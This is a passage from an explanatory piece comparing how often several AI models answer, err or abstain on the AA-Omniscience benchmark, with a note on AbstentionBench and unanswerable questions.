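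| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 answer nearly the same share of questions, so most of the difference between them comes from what they know or can work out rather than how often they abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains much more often. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gives about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it loses about one correct answer for every two errors it avoids. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only for users who think an error does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

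Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate in the new version, at 4% by the company's definition. It isn't among the top three for the main score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left at least half without a complete answer. Both Google models show that a frontier model can now abstain on a large share of hard questions. The scores don't show whether this is due to training, a separate filter or something else.

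All the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers. Models also need to abstain when a question leaves out necessary information or rests on a false premise. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites it as evidence that modern models still abstain poorly across many kinds of unanswerable question, and that fine-tuning can make them worse at abstaining. Training a model to abstain only when it doesn't know a fact could therefore improve its AA-Omniscience score without making it better at noticing that a question has no answer.
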